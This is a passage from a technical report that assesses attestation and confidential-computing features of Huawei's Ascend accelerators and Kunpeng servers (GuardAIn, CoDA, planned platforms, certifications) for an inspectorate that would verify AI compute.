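Dhar and colleagues designed GuardAIn for a cloud with three parties that distrust one another. The model provider wants to keep its weights secret, the data provider wants to keep its prompts secret, and the cloud provider operates the machine. All three trust only the NPU. GuardAIn resembles the NPU TEE in this respect, whereas Nvidia's confidential computing also needs a trusted environment on the host.

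The researchers built GuardAIn on an Ascend 910A by modifying the firmware, driver and runtime software. The chip has 32 AI cores for neural-network calculations and four general-purpose AI CPU cores. A separate control processor runs the firmware and manages the connection to the host, and a task scheduler assigns tasks to the cores. GuardAIn runs its security functions in the firmware and its encryption on the AI CPU cores, so it needs no new hardware.

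At start-up, the NPU measures its firmware. For each new session, it derives temporary keys from this measurement and a root key in the chip's eFuses, much as DICE does. The NPU then agrees a shared key with each provider through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for creating a shared secret over a line that others can read. In a simple version, the NPU and the provider choose secret numbers u and v and send each other gᵘ and gᵛ, where g is a public number. Both can then compute gᵘᵛ. The host relays both messages but cannot compute gᵘᵛ, because the exchange uses arithmetic in which nobody can practically recover u from gᵘ or v from gᵛ.

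The host could still pretend to be the NPU, so the exchange must also authenticate the chip. During the exchange, the NPU sends a signed measurement of its firmware, and a provider can refuse to continue if the firmware is old or altered. At the end, the NPU shares one key, K_M, with the model provider and a different key, K_D, with the data provider. It stores both in its hardware security module.

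The model provider encrypts the weights and operator programs with K_M, and the data provider encrypts its prompts with K_D. The host can then store and copy these files but can't read them. It can still see how many layers the model has and how they connect, because the runtime software on the host needs this structure to prepare the work. The model provider can replace the layer names with random text.

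### Locking the memory before decrypting it

The NPU cannot run an encrypted model, so its memory must at some point hold the unencrypted weights. GuardAIn makes sure the host has lost access to that memory by then. A unit called the SMMU uses a table of permitted mappings to control which parts of the NPU's memory the host can reach. If the NPU deletes the mapping for a region, the host can no longer read or write there.

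Dhar and colleagues describe a run as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory, and then sends the command to execute the model.
2. The task scheduler intercepts the command and tells the NPU's memory manager to delete the host's mappings for the model, the data and the workspace.
3. The memory manager confirms that the host has no access. If the deletion fails, the NPU aborts the run.
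4. The NPU checks that the host has not changed the model or the sequence of tasks.
5. The AI CPU cores decrypt the model and the data in place, and the NPU runs the model.
6. The AI CPU cores encrypt the output with K_D. Only then does the NPU restore the host's access to the output.
7. The NPU overwrites the input with zeros before it accepts the next one. At the end of the session, it erases the model too.

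The host can interrupt the NPU between these steps but gains nothing by doing so, because the scheduler starts decryption only after the memory manager's confirmation. The scheduler also releases the output only after encryption has succeeded.

The memory manager also keeps a list of the regions in use and their purposes, and GuardAIn rejects any output region that overlaps memory already in use. Without this list, a malicious host could assign the output to the same addresses as the weights, and the NPU might then release the weights as part of the output.

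The control processor blocks debugging commands, including those that inspect memory and profile operators, because the host could use them to learn about the model. Some of these commands would help an inspector measure how hard the chip was working, so a version of GuardAIn for governance would have to provide that information in another way.

### Checking the sequence of tasks

Encryption and locked memory are not enough, because the host also writes the list of tasks that the NPU carries out. For example, to multiply two matrices, the host queues tasks to copy them to the NPU, multiply them and copy the result back. A malicious host could add a task that copies some of the weights into the result. GuardAIn prevents this with a check that Dhar and colleagues call model and task attestation.

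The check uses message authentication codes (MACs), short values that only someone with the right key can calculate. Suppose the model has three operator programs, B₁, B₂ and B₃. The model provider first computes a code for each program and then one for the whole sequence:

sᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ) and s = MAC(K_M, s₁ ∥ s₂ ∥ s₃).

It gives s to the data provider, who learns nothing about the programs from it. The host decides at which addresses in the NPU's memory the three programs will go, and sends the data provider this list of addresses, a. The data provider returns

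P₁ = MAC(K_D, a) and P₂ = MAC(K_D, s).

When the host sends the command to run the model, the NPU locks the memory, including the task queue. The scheduler reads the starting address of each program from the queue and recalculates P₁. If the host has added, removed or reordered a task, the result does not match and the run stops. The AI CPU then decrypts the program at each address, checks its individual code and recalculates s and P₂.

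The NPU needs both checks because the host chose the addresses. The host could give the data provider a list in the wrong order and queue the tasks in that same order, and P₁ would still match. But the NPU would then find the programs in the wrong order, and P₂ would fail.

A task also specifies where its program reads and writes data. In the published protocol, P₁ covers only the programs' starting addresses, so it is unclear whether the NPU would detect it if the host changed the data addresses before the lock. The rule against overlapping output regions blocks one obvious way to steal weights, but an inspectorate would want the task check to cover every address.

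For training, the model provider has to prepare the whole calculation in advance. Training repeats three stages: processing examples, calculating how each weight contributed to the error, and updating the weights. GuardAIn combines these stages into one fixed sequence that the NPU can check. This suits a long run with settled code better than research where the code changes from hour to hour.

The protocol also assumes that the model provider and the data provider are separate parties. A laboratory that runs its own model on its own servers is both, so outsiders would learn nothing from the check unless they held one of the keys or received the result from the chip.

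### How much GuardAIn slows the chip

Dhar and colleagues tested inference on GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million weights, and on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Code Llama with 7 to 13 billion weights. They tested training on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and on nanoGPT, a small language model with 162 million weights.

| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, inference with 50 tokens of input | 16.03% |
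| GPT-Neo, inference with 2,000 tokens of input | 0.91% |
| Llama models, inference | Generally under 0.1% |
| nanoGPT, training | 0.16% |
| ResNet-152, training with 256 images at a time | 0.00034% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The overhead shrinks with longer inputs because encryption time grows in proportion to input length, while the model's computation time grows faster. It also shrinks with larger models because GuardAIn decrypts the weights only once, when it loads them, and then handles only short inputs and outputs.

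Models take longer to load. GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer, but this added only about 0.17 seconds. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, changing the memory mappings took about seven seconds with 4-kilobyte pages. With 1-gigabyte pages, it took about 15 microseconds per page. Either delay would hardly matter for a cloud service that loads a model in the morning and runs it all day.

The inference tests gave identical results with and without GuardAIn, as expected, since it does not alter the model. The researchers used models that were small even for 2025, because a single 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory and the largest Llama model they tested nearly filled it. They expect the relative overhead to fall further with larger models. That is plausible on one chip, but larger models need several chips, where it may not hold.

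### What the prototype assumes about shipped chips

GuardAIn depends on firmware that customers do not have. It needed only about 2,000 lines of changes to the Ascend software and ran on an accelerator that Huawei launched in 2019. This suggests that a signed firmware update could add strong on-chip protection to some existing cards if Huawei cooperated with the verifier. Without that cooperation, GuardAIn helps a verifier very little, because the firmware is closed, Huawei controls the signing keys, and the researchers did not plan to release their code. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that this could make the results hard to reproduce.

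The design also needs a trustworthy way to link keys to genuine chips. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has the certificates needed for an authenticated key exchange. An inspectorate could not rely on certificates from the operator it was checking, so it would want certificates that trace back to Huawei or to a body that had examined the chips in the factory.

According to the same researchers, the vendor programs the root key into the NPU during manufacture, so Huawei could have kept copies of the 910A's root keys. They describe the key as non-extractable, but this refers to reading it out of the finished chip.

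The GuardAIn paper claims that a malicious cloud provider with physical access cannot break the system, because everything that enters or leaves the NPU is encrypted. This encryption protects against someone who taps the connection between the host and the card. However, the weights are unencrypted in the card's memory while the model runs, and the paper excludes side-channel attacks from its analysis. It does not test what an owner could do by opening the chip's package or measuring its power use.

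GuardAIn also protects only one user's work on one NPU at a time. Several chips can each run their own copy of a model that fits on a single chip. But if a model is spread over several chips, they constantly exchange intermediate results, and GuardAIn would have to encrypt all of this traffic. The link between 910A chips carries up to 60 gigabytes per second. The four AI CPU cores together encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, and about 1.6 for larger blocks of data, so they are about ten times too slow at best. The GuardAIn paper concludes that encrypting this traffic would require dedicated hardware. Large training runs spread their work over many chips that exchange data in this way, so they would be the hardest workloads for this kind of protection to cover. Huawei's white paper lists confidential computing across whole clusters and SuperPoDs among its future plans.

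## Does a host's attestation cover the Ascend card attached to it?

There is no documented way to request a report from the Ascend chip itself, so an inspectorate might try to learn about the card through the host. A program in a confidential virtual machine (cVM) could read the card's serial number and workload from the driver and send them in signed messages.

Whether the inspectorate could believe those messages depends on the connection between the two chips. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for protecting many kinds of accelerator, describes two ways an accelerator and its host communicate. The processor sends commands and reads the card's status through memory-mapped I/O, in which the card's control registers appear as memory addresses. The card fetches data and returns results through direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write the server's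 memory directly. Both kinds of traffic pass through the PCIe root complex, the part of the processor that connects it to plug-in cards.

Normally the host controls both the virtual machine and the card. A confidential virtual machine (cVM) blocks the host from its memory, but this also blocks an ordinary card, which belongs to the normal world. Data for the card then has to pass through shared memory, where the host can read or change anything the cVM has not encrypted. Huawei's Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA) addresses this by giving the cVM direct use of the card (device passthrough) and keeping the host's software out.

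### How CoDA connects a card to a cVM

CoDA relies on two parts of the Kunpeng processor, the system memory management unit (SMMU) and Huawei's PCIe protection controller (PCIPC). The SMMU, like the one on the Ascend chip, uses a table of permitted mappings. It translates the addresses that devices request and blocks any request without an entry in the table. PCIPC sits in the root complex. It adds a selector to the bus that works with the SMMU to control traffic in both directions, according to Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)*.

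In outline, passthrough works as follows:

1. The administrator enables the SMMU in the BIOS and virtCCA in the host's Linux, finds the card's address on the PCIe bus, and writes that address into the cVM's configuration file.
2. The host's Linux detaches the card from its usual driver and hands it to VFIO, the standard Linux framework for giving devices to virtual machines.
3. PCIPC makes the card a secure device, which host software can no longer access.
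4. A separate SMMU table in the secure world maps the card's addresses to the cVM's memory.
5. The guest finds the card on its own bus, loads the ordinary driver and uses the card much as a physical server would.

Neither the card nor its driver needs changes, and the traffic avoids the copying and encryption that slow other methods down. Huawei tested CoDA with NVMe drives, which are fast solid-state drives attached by PCIe. Its white paper reports that cVMs read and wrote as fast as ordinary virtual machines, and about twice as fast as with virtio, the usual software method for sharing a device. Huawei does not name the drives or give the raw figures, and it publishes no comparable result for an accelerator. Passthrough can still reduce performance. For the newer Kunpeng 950, Huawei's *Specifications* put the average loss in network and disk tests below 15 percent and the maximum below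 20 percent.

The early version of PCIPC isolated devices by root port, the point where one branch of the PCIe bus leaves the processor. It could not separate parts of a single device, a problem for cloud providers that share one card among several customers. Such cards use the SR-IOV standard to appear as one physical function, for administration, and several virtual functions, each of which can be assigned to a different virtual machine. In the updated CoDA, the host can still configure the virtual functions through the physical one. The physical function's DMA uses the normal SMMU table, while the virtual functions' DMA uses the secure table.

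This is less flexible in practice than the white paper suggests. Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* says that once a cVM receives one virtual function, the whole physical device switches permanently to the secure state, and the host can no longer operate the functions it kept. The supported devices are a Huawei drive and network cards from Huawei and Mellanox. They include no Ascend card, so for now a verifier should expect a cVM to receive a whole Ascend card or none.

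### What the token leaves out

A trusted application under iTrustee is limited by its dependence on the host's driver. CoDA removes that dependence. The Ascend driver can be part of an agreed guest image, and host software cannot change the readings on their way from the card.

The guest still cannot verify which device is attached to it. Huawei's white paper describes CoDA's lack of any need for security authentication from the device as an advantage. Huawei's *Enabling Device Passthrough* lists it as a limitation, saying that virtCCA passthrough "does not support device authentication". The administrator selects the card by its bus address, and Linux kernel code for CoDA by the developer gongchangsui also records each device by that address, together with the virtual machine that uses it. An address such as 17:00.0 identifies a position on the bus, so any card the owner plugs in there will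 have the same address.

Unless someone binds a separate NPU report to the cVM's token, the token therefore does not prove which card is attached, or that the card is a genuine Ascend. None of the token's documented fields records whether a card is present. An owner could move the card to another server and replace it with an older one. A well-funded owner could program an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured) to respond as an Ascend would, with a copied serial number and a load of 5 percent. The guest would sign both figures without detecting that they were false. It also could not detect other cards in the same server that the owner had not passed through to it.

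The physical link between the host and the card is another weakness. Huawei's white paper describes CoDA as encrypting and isolating the path to the device, but also says that the device does not have to support encryption. A card that cannot decrypt has to receive unencrypted data. An owner who put equipment between the slot and the card could presumably read or change that data, unless the guest's software and the card used their own encryption.

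A false card could also attack the guest. The SMMU can translate a device's memory addresses in two stages, as is done for a cVM's programs. The guest controls stage 1, and the TMM, virtCCA's monitor, controls stage 2. Both of Huawei's passthrough manuals state that passthrough does not support stage 1, so the guest has no table of its own to confine the card to a few areas of memory. The card can therefore probably reach all the memory that the TMM has assigned to that cVM. This is harmless if the card works as intended, but a purpose-built device could copy a reporting program's signing key, or alter the program after the TMM had measured it, and the token would look the same.

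Huawei's published procedure does not require the guest to accept or reject the card. An inspectorate could keep its signing key in a second cVM with no devices, but it would need evidence that the owner had not attached a device to that cVM too.

### How TDISP authenticates the device

The industry standard for this problem is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Broadly, trusted software on the host requests the device's certificate and signed measurements, and the two ends encrypt the PCIe link. The device then locks its configuration. The guest, or a verifier acting for it, examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the device. The device gets access to the guest's private memory only after it is accepted, and it leaves the trusted state if anyone later changes the locked configuration.

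| | CoDA | TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| How the host identifies the card | By its bus address | By a certificate and signed measurements |
| Data on the PCIe link | Not encrypted by the card | Encrypted and checked for changes |
| When the card can reach private memory | After the host and the TMM set up the mapping | After the guest accepts the card |
| Hardware required | A Kunpeng with PCIPC and almost any PCIe card | Support in both the processor and the card |

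Huawei took a different route because TDISP designs do not work with older or non-compliant hardware, as the last row shows and Wang and colleagues also note. The software was also unfinished in July 2026, when *Ubuntu's virtualization hardware enablement (HWE) stack* (Loutfi, 2026) listed trusted device assignment among the features that developers were still building and adding to Linux.

CoDA is a reasonable compromise for a cloud customer worried about a curious administrator or a hacked hypervisor, because few cloud providers would build a counterfeit accelerator to spy on a tenant. A laboratory hiding a large training run from an inspectorate would have much more reason to build one.

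Wang and colleagues propose an intermediate design, which places a separate security controller with its own root of trust between the accelerator and the PCIe bus, and encrypts traffic between the controller and the cVM. Their prototype worked with five accelerators from Nvidia, Tenstorrent and the Chinese company Enflame, and slowed language models by 0.05 to 5.67 percent. They did not test an Ascend. Such a controller could suit an inspectorate because someone other than Huawei could build it. However, the design assumes the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code, so it still requires trust in the accelerator's manufacturer.

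### What customers can use today

The first accelerators in Huawei's passthrough instructions were Nvidia's. *在机密虚机中使用GPU搭配vLLM推理框架部署Llama2大模型* (张强, May 2025) explains how to run a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a GPU inside a cVM. The instructions are for newer Kunpeng 920 processors, such as the 7270Z and 7280Z. Huawei's manual lists Nvidia's A100 and L20 as verified. The A100 has no confidential computing features of its own, and CoDA does not need it to have any. Huawei also has a guide for running inference on the C500, a GPU from the Chinese company MetaX.

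Support for Ascend came later, in virtCCA 1.6.0, which added passthrough of a single 310P, an Ascend inference chip, according to Huawei's *Change Description* for that version. Version 1.7.0 added support for single-card Ascend inference in confidential containers, according to Huawei's *Feature Updates*. The entry does not name the chip, so it may again be the 310P rather than one of the 910 or 950 chips that laboratories use for training.

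Huawei's *V1.0 Documentation* for the CCA Kit covers the latest release found, which is part of a newer software package, 26.1.RC1. The release adds passthrough on the Kunpeng 950, where PCIPC assigns devices to cVMs in Arm's Realm world, again without changes to the device, according to Huawei's *PF Passthrough*. The supported devices are network cards, NVMe drives and hardware for China's SM encryption algorithms. No Ascend card is listed, so a customer who moves to the newer processor may at first lose the documented support for Ascend. None of these releases mentions training or the use of several Ascend cards in one cVM.

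Nvidia is further ahead in attesting the accelerator itself. The *Release Notes* for its confidential containers list passthrough of one or several GPUs on its HGX B300 platform. Red Hat, an American software company, offers a preview of a system that checks the GPU's own attestation before deploying a workload. This makes the GPU part of the evidence, which the Ascend card is not in the documented setup.

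Huawei's limit of one card may exist because PCIPC controls only traffic that passes through the Kunpeng's root complex, while Ascend chips in larger servers also have direct links to each other. A host that still controlled a neighbouring card might be able to reach a protected card over such a link. Huawei would have to secure those links before it could safely give a cVM one card out of eight, or spread a model over all of them.

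### What Huawei plans for the two chips together

Huawei's white paper describes a combined Ascend and Kunpeng platform that would close much of this gap. The platform connects the cVM on the Kunpeng to the NPU TEE on the Ascend. Each chip has its own root of trust, measures its software and supports remote attestation. An extended security protocol on the bus between the chips blocks traffic from outside the two trusted areas. Huawei also mentions a protocol for transferring trust between devices and a shared scheme for mapping memory securely, but gives no message formats for either.

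This description does not make clear whether a verifier would receive one joint report or two separate ones. Two roots of trust would produce two signatures, and both could be valid even if the chips were in different servers. Huawei describes the platform in the present tense, as if it already exists, but the virtCCA releases for Ascend mention only passthrough and inference, not joint attestation.

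Huawei Cloud has a more specific plan, called xEnclave, which would combine an enclave on the processor with TEEs on accelerators. It would succeed QingTian Enclaves, isolated environments that a customer can already split off from a rented virtual machine and attest separately. Before any confidential AI job started, each TEE would have to authenticate itself to a "distributed" root of trust, spread over several components. This root would check the device's hardware identity and measurements and add the results to a register the way a TPM does.

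The customer could then attest the whole group at once, and replacing any NPU would change the final value. Huawei would also divide the measurements and xEnclave's private keys among several roots of trust, so a flaw in one would not compromise the cluster. This would help protect a foreign inspectorate against a flawed component but not against a dishonest manufacturer, since Huawei would presumably supply all the roots. A laboratory with its own servers might not have xEnclave.

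Large clusters need protection between the chips as well. Huawei proposes a system called Unisec, which forms "trusted groups" for particular tasks and admits only nodes and chips that have passed a trusted measurement. The members share a master key M, from which they derive a different data key for each session, in outline

Kᵢ = F(M, i).

A chip can recalculate Kᵢ when needed, so it does not have to store thousands of keys. Huawei claims speeds from hundreds of gigabits to terabits per second. One terabit per second is 125 gigabytes per second, about twice the capacity of the link between the older 910A chips. Huawei does not describe a signed list of a group's members, which would help an inspector by showing which chips had worked on the same job.

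Huawei's largest clusters use its own interconnect, UnifiedBus. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei has opened the specification for version 2.0, which it designed to link more than 10,000 NPUs in a SuperPoD and eventually a million in a larger cluster. The white paper describes Unisec as covering links within and between nodes, but does not say that UnifiedBus or any particular chip uses it. PCIPC protects only PCIe, so it would not protect UnifiedBus links.

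| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| One Ascend 310P passed through to a cVM | Released in virtCCA 1.6.0 |
| Inference on one Ascend card in a confidential container | Released in virtCCA 1.7.0 |
| Passthrough on the Kunpeng 950 | Released, with no Ascend card among the supported devices |
| Combined Ascend and Kunpeng platform | Described in the white paper, but absent from these release notes |
| xEnclave | Planned by Huawei Cloud |
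| Unisec | Proposed, with no product named |

### How to bind the two reports

Suppose Huawei did provide a way to request the NPU's report. An inspectorate could send the same nonce to the cVM and the card and ask each to sign it. Both answers would be fresh, but the owner could get the token from one server and the NPU report from a card in another. The reports also need to be tied together with keys:

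1. The inspectorate sends a nonce, n, to an agreed reporting program in the cVM.
2. The program creates a key pair and gives the card n and the public key, K.
3. The card creates a temporary key pair with public key E. It measures its firmware as m and signs everything with its attestation key: r = Sign_NPU(n, K, E, m).
4. The program checks the card's certificate and signature and confirms that r contains its own K. It then requests a token from the TMM with the challenge c = H(n ∥ K ∥ r).
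5. The program and the card use their key pairs to agree a secret session key. From then on, they use it to encrypt and authenticate every command and result.
6. The inspectorate receives r and the token, checks both signatures and sets of certificates, and recalculates c.

The challenge links this NPU report to this cVM. The temporary key links the report to the card that does the work, because only the card that signed r has the private half of E. A counterfeit card could forward the request for a report to a genuine Ascend, but it could not decrypt the commands. The inspectorate also has to know that the guest sends work only through this encrypted channel, so both sides must agree on the guest's software and be able to verify it.

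In the current version of CoDA, a malicious device could undermine this exchange, because it could probably read the guest's private key from memory as soon as the guest created it. To prevent this, either the TMM would have to block the card's DMA until step 4 had succeeded, or the guest would need a stage 1 table that confined the card to a small buffer. Huawei could presumably add the block in an update, since the TMM is its own software.

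The card would also need new functions. Huawei does not document an NPU report that accepts a nonce or a key from the requester. But the GuardAIn prototype already exchanges this kind of data with remote users, so adding a similar exchange between the card and a cVM looks feasible through a firmware update, at least for a single card.

Even then, an owner could put a relay in the slot that forwards all the encrypted traffic to a genuine Ascend card elsewhere. Both reports would pass and correctly identify the card that did the work, but that card would not be in the server that attested to it.

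## Which systems have these features, and who has tested them?

Huawei makes most of its security claims for Ascend or Kunpeng as a whole, but an inspectorate would have to check particular chips in particular servers, some of them several years old. In this section's tables, "documented" means a Huawei manual explains how to use the feature on that hardware. "Announced" means Huawei claims the feature for the whole product line but has no known manual for that chip. "Not found" means a limited search turned up neither.

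### Support by chip and by host

| Ascend chip | Usual host | Secure boot | Use in a confidential virtual machine | NPU TEE | NPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310P (inference) | Kunpeng 920 or x86 | Announced | Documented, for one card | Announced | Announced |
| 910 (2019) | Kunpeng 920 or x86 | Announced | Not found | Announced | Announced |
| 910B | Kunpeng 920 or x86 | Announced | Not found | Announced | Announced |
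| 910C | Kunpeng 920 | Announced | Not found | Announced | Announced |
| 950PR and 950DT | Probably Kunpeng 950, or x86 for single cards | Announced | Not found | Announced | Announced |

The entries for the NPU TEE and attestation are the same for every chip only because Huawei doesn't name a generation in its white paper. They probably overstate what the older chips can do. Dhar and colleagues had to modify the 2019 chip's firmware to protect its memory from the host, which would probably have been unnecessary if the chip already had an NPU TEE. The 950 is the most likely to have one, because it was the next generation when Huawei published the white paper.

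The remaining features belong to the host:

| Host | Secure boot | iTrustee | Confidential virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng 920, original model | Documented | Documented, if the buyer ordered the TrustZone Kit | Research prototype only |
| Kunpeng 920, newer model | Documented | Not found | Documented, with virtCCA |
| Kunpeng 950 | Documented | Not found | Documented, with CCA |
| x86 server | Depends on the server's maker | Not available | Depends on the processor's maker |

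Kunpeng's secure boot manual treats Huawei's processors as one group, so the first column may omit differences between models. iTrustee may also run on the newer processors, which still have TrustZone. Kunpeng says the CCA Kit is for "a new Kunpeng 950 processor model", which could mean only some versions of the 950 support it.

An x86 host has none of Huawei's processor features, but it could still report its start-up. Huawei says Ascend servers work with standard TPMs.

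### How much of the installed base could each feature reach?

No known public estimate divides Huawei's shipments by both chip and host, so only rough bounds are possible. The best counts are for 910C chips in Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs. Glenn K. Lockwood, who compiles Huawei's keynotes and technical papers on his personal website, puts the number of these machines at more than 300 in September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. At 384 chips each, a thousand full SuperPoDs would contain 384,000 chips, not counting any 910Cs in smaller servers.

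Every Ascend chip has secure boot, if Huawei's general claim is right. iTrustee is available only on servers whose buyers ordered it, and Huawei doesn't publish how many there are. The 310P is the only Ascend chip that Huawei names as usable in a confidential virtual machine, so as far as the manuals show, none of the chips in the SuperPoDs can be used in one.

If the NPU TEE needs only firmware, an update might add it to hundreds of thousands of existing chips. If it needs a circuit that first appeared in the 950, very few chips had it before 2026. Huawei began selling the Atlas 350, a card with the 950PR, in March 2026.

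A security feature introduced with a new generation of chips could cover a large part of Huawei's capacity within a year or two, even if no older chip received it. At the rate IDC estimated for the first half of 2026, Huawei ships about 1.1 million accelerators a year, roughly three times the number in a thousand SuperPoDs. According to Lockwood, Huawei plans to release the two versions of the Ascend 960 in the first and third quarters of 2027, and the 970 in 2028. Manufacturers settle a chip's circuits long before they sell it, so the 970 is probably the first chip whose hardware an agreement reached in 2026 could influence. For the 950 and 960, the agreement would have to rely on firmware.

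Most of this hardware is in China and will probably stay there. Malaysia was considering the 910C for a national AI programme in September 2026, but Huawei said strong demand in China would keep it from expanding fully abroad.

### What the Common Criteria certificates cover

Huawei supports some of its claims with certificates under the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a "security target" that defines the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions in which it will operate. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how thorough the evaluation was, and a plus sign means it included extra requirements. A high level does not guarantee a secure product, because the laboratory evaluates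 only what the security target includes.

For Kunpeng, Huawei claims EAL4+ or EAL5+ for the boot programs BSBC and BaseBIOS, the HSM and the iBMC. It also claims EAL4+ for iTrustee and EAL6+ for its kernel. Certificates exist under all these names. The Dutch certification scheme reported on two versions of BSBC in NSCIB (2020) and NSCIB (2022), and on BaseBIOS in NSCIB (2023). Huawei sponsored these evaluations, as manufacturers usually do. The public database sec-certs lists the level for BaseBIOS and has entries for the iBMC and Huawei's HongMeng kernel.

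| Component | Version | Level | Date | Intended platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSBC | 1.5 and 2.0 | EAL4+ or EAL5+, according to Huawei | October 2020 and February 2022 | Not established |
| BaseBIOS | 2.0 | EAL5+ | January 2023 | Not established |
| HSM management firmware | 2.0, build B006 | EAL4+ | November 2023 to November 2028 | Network devices such as firewalls and routers |
| iBMC | 3.03.00.21 | EAL4+ | Not established | Servers |
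| iTrustee | 5.0 | EAL4+ | November 2021 | Mate and P series phones |
| HongMeng kernel | V100R006 | EAL6+ | By August 2023 | Smart devices |

The HSM certificate is the most relevant to governance because it covers attestation. According to the security target, Huawei (2023), the firmware measures a device at start-up and while it runs, and signs the results. It can also supply a unique device identity stored in the hardware. Software on the main processor sends the evidence to a remote server, which appraises it. SGS Brightsight, a laboratory that specialises in security evaluations, assessed the firmware against highly capable attackers, and the firmware passed.

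However, the evaluation covered only the management firmware. It excluded the HSM's hardware, the boot programs beneath the firmware, the external memory and the cryptographic operations, which the hardware performs, according to sec-certs' *Huawei HSM 2.0 Management Firmware version B006*. The security target also assumes that no unauthorised person can physically reach the device, an assumption that fails when the suspect owns the server.

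The certificate also does not show who might hold copies of the keys. The manufacturer sets each platform's keys and certificates when it installs the HSM on a circuit board, but the evaluators examined the firmware's design, development, testing and delivery, which come before that step. The security target leaves the later steps to a separate certification of the complete product.

The same document helps fill a gap in the Kunpeng boot manual, which does not show what checks the HSM's own firmware. In the certified design, this firmware is encrypted in flash memory, and the second-stage bootloader decrypts and authenticates the firmware before it runs. If Kunpeng follows this design, the second-stage bootloader is BaseBIOS.

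The iTrustee certificate applies less directly to the servers. Huawei's *Privacy and Security Certifications* dates it to 11 November 2021. Huawei's security target covers only the software, on phones with Huawei's Kirin chips. It excludes the chip, secure boot and all trusted applications, and the evaluated functions do not include remote attestation. Huawei later cited EAL4+ for iTrustee on Kunpeng, but the known certificate covers neither the server version nor the parts of it that produce attestation reports. If the iTrustee certificate is valid for five years, as the HSM certificate is, it expires in November 2026.

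Salmon (2023), in *Huawei obtains security certification for smart device OSs*, reported that the kernel's EAL6+ certification was for phones and other smart devices. Huawei gives no version number for the kernel inside iTrustee on Kunpeng, so it is also unclear whether the servers run the certified version.

None of the certificates found so far names an Ascend chip. Those for BSBC and BaseBIOS are the most likely to apply to Ascend, because Huawei mentions both programs in the Ascend section of its white paper. An inspectorate should check their full security targets to see which chips the laboratory used. Even if the laboratory used an Ascend chip, the certificates would be evidence about the boot code, not about the NPU TEE or the NPU's measurement report.

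Each certificate also applies only to an exact version. An operator relying on the iBMC certificate would have to stay on version 3.03.00.21 and forgo later security fixes, unless Huawei had each new version evaluated. Few operators would skip security fixes to stay certified, so inspectors should expect uncertified versions in ordinary use.

### What outside reviewers found in iTrustee

iTrustee 2.0 received EAL2+ certification for use on phones with the Kirin 960 and 970. SERTIT (2018), a report by Norway's certification authority, describes problems found during the evaluation, which certificates rarely show. The evaluators reviewed the design with Huawei, listed possible weaknesses and tried to exploit them, and some attempts succeeded. Huawei then removed some features from the scope of the evaluation and tightened the rules of an offline check on trusted applications. The evaluators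 repeated some of the tests, and the product passed.

The tighter rules may have closed a weakness. But a feature removed from the evaluation is still in the phone, and customers then have no assurance about it. The authority warns that certification doesn't guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities.

The evaluators tested only the Kirin 960 and applied the result to the 970 because they found no security-relevant differences between the two chips. Extending the result to Kunpeng would be much harder to justify, since Huawei changed iTrustee for servers. The next known security target, Huawei (2019), was for version 3.0 on the Kirin 980, also a phone chip.

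Academic researchers Marcel Busch, Johannes Westphal and Tilo Müller reverse-engineered an earlier generation of Huawei's secure-world software without the company's help. Their paper, *Unearthing the TrustedCore* (2020), covers the software on Huawei phones, then called TrustedCore. It reports weaknesses in how the software protected stored keys and the code of trusted applications, and a programming error that let the researchers run their own code in the secure world. The P9 Lite, released in 2016, had all of these flaws. The P20 Lite, released in 2018, had only some of them, which suggests that Huawei had corrected part of the design in between.

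These old phone flaws are not evidence that current Kunpeng servers have the same ones. The program file for iTrustee 5.0 is still called "sec_trustedcore.img", though, which suggests some continuity. The study also shows how much a determined outsider can find in a system after years of commercial use. No independent study of this kind is known for iTrustee on Kunpeng, virtCCA or the NPU TEE. Huawei employees co-wrote the detailed papers on both virtCCA and protecting Ascend chips.

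Researchers with physical access have defeated attestation on other manufacturers' hardware, so the absence of published attacks on Huawei's servers is little reassurance.

Huawei's list of fixed vulnerabilities might also omit flaws in iTrustee. According to Huawei's index page, *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing*, the list that comes with the TrustZone Kit covers open-source and third-party software, but Huawei wrote iTrustee itself. A verifier would want Huawei to notify it directly of any flaw that could let an owner forge a report, and to identify the affected versions. Otherwise the verifier might keep accepting the hash of firmware that Huawei already knew to be broken.

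### China's standard for data-centre accelerators

The Common Criteria certificates cover components that many kinds of product use. The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) has published a standard specifically for AI accelerators, *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), numbered T/CSAC 024-2025. It took effect on 28 May 2026. It is a "group standard", China's term for a voluntary standard published by an association rather than the state.

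Twenty-three organisations drafted it, led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Huawei was one of them, so it helped write tests that might be used on its own chips. Its competitors Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, also took part, as did large customers such as China Mobile. This broad participation could be useful for an international agreement, which would need requirements for other Chinese chips as well as Ascend.

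The standard covers seven areas. A chip must meet the mandatory requirements to conform, and the manufacturer decides whether to have it tested on the recommended ones.

| Area | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Unique identifier | Identity certificate based on the hardware root of trust; resistance to side-channel and fault-injection attacks |
| Interfaces | A way to close debugging ports; authentication for their use; no route around the chip's protections to its internal memory | None |
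| Firmware | No serious flaw that has been public for more than six months; backup and recovery; verified updates; no return to older versions | Secure boot; protection of the boot firmware while the chip runs |
| Secure storage | Protected storage on the chip for keys | None |
| Cryptography | At least level 1 of a Chinese standard for security chips | None |
| Fault detection | Alarms or logs for power loss, broken links and damaged firmware | None |
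| Data protection | None | Built-in root key; encryption of models and data with keys derived from it; TEE |

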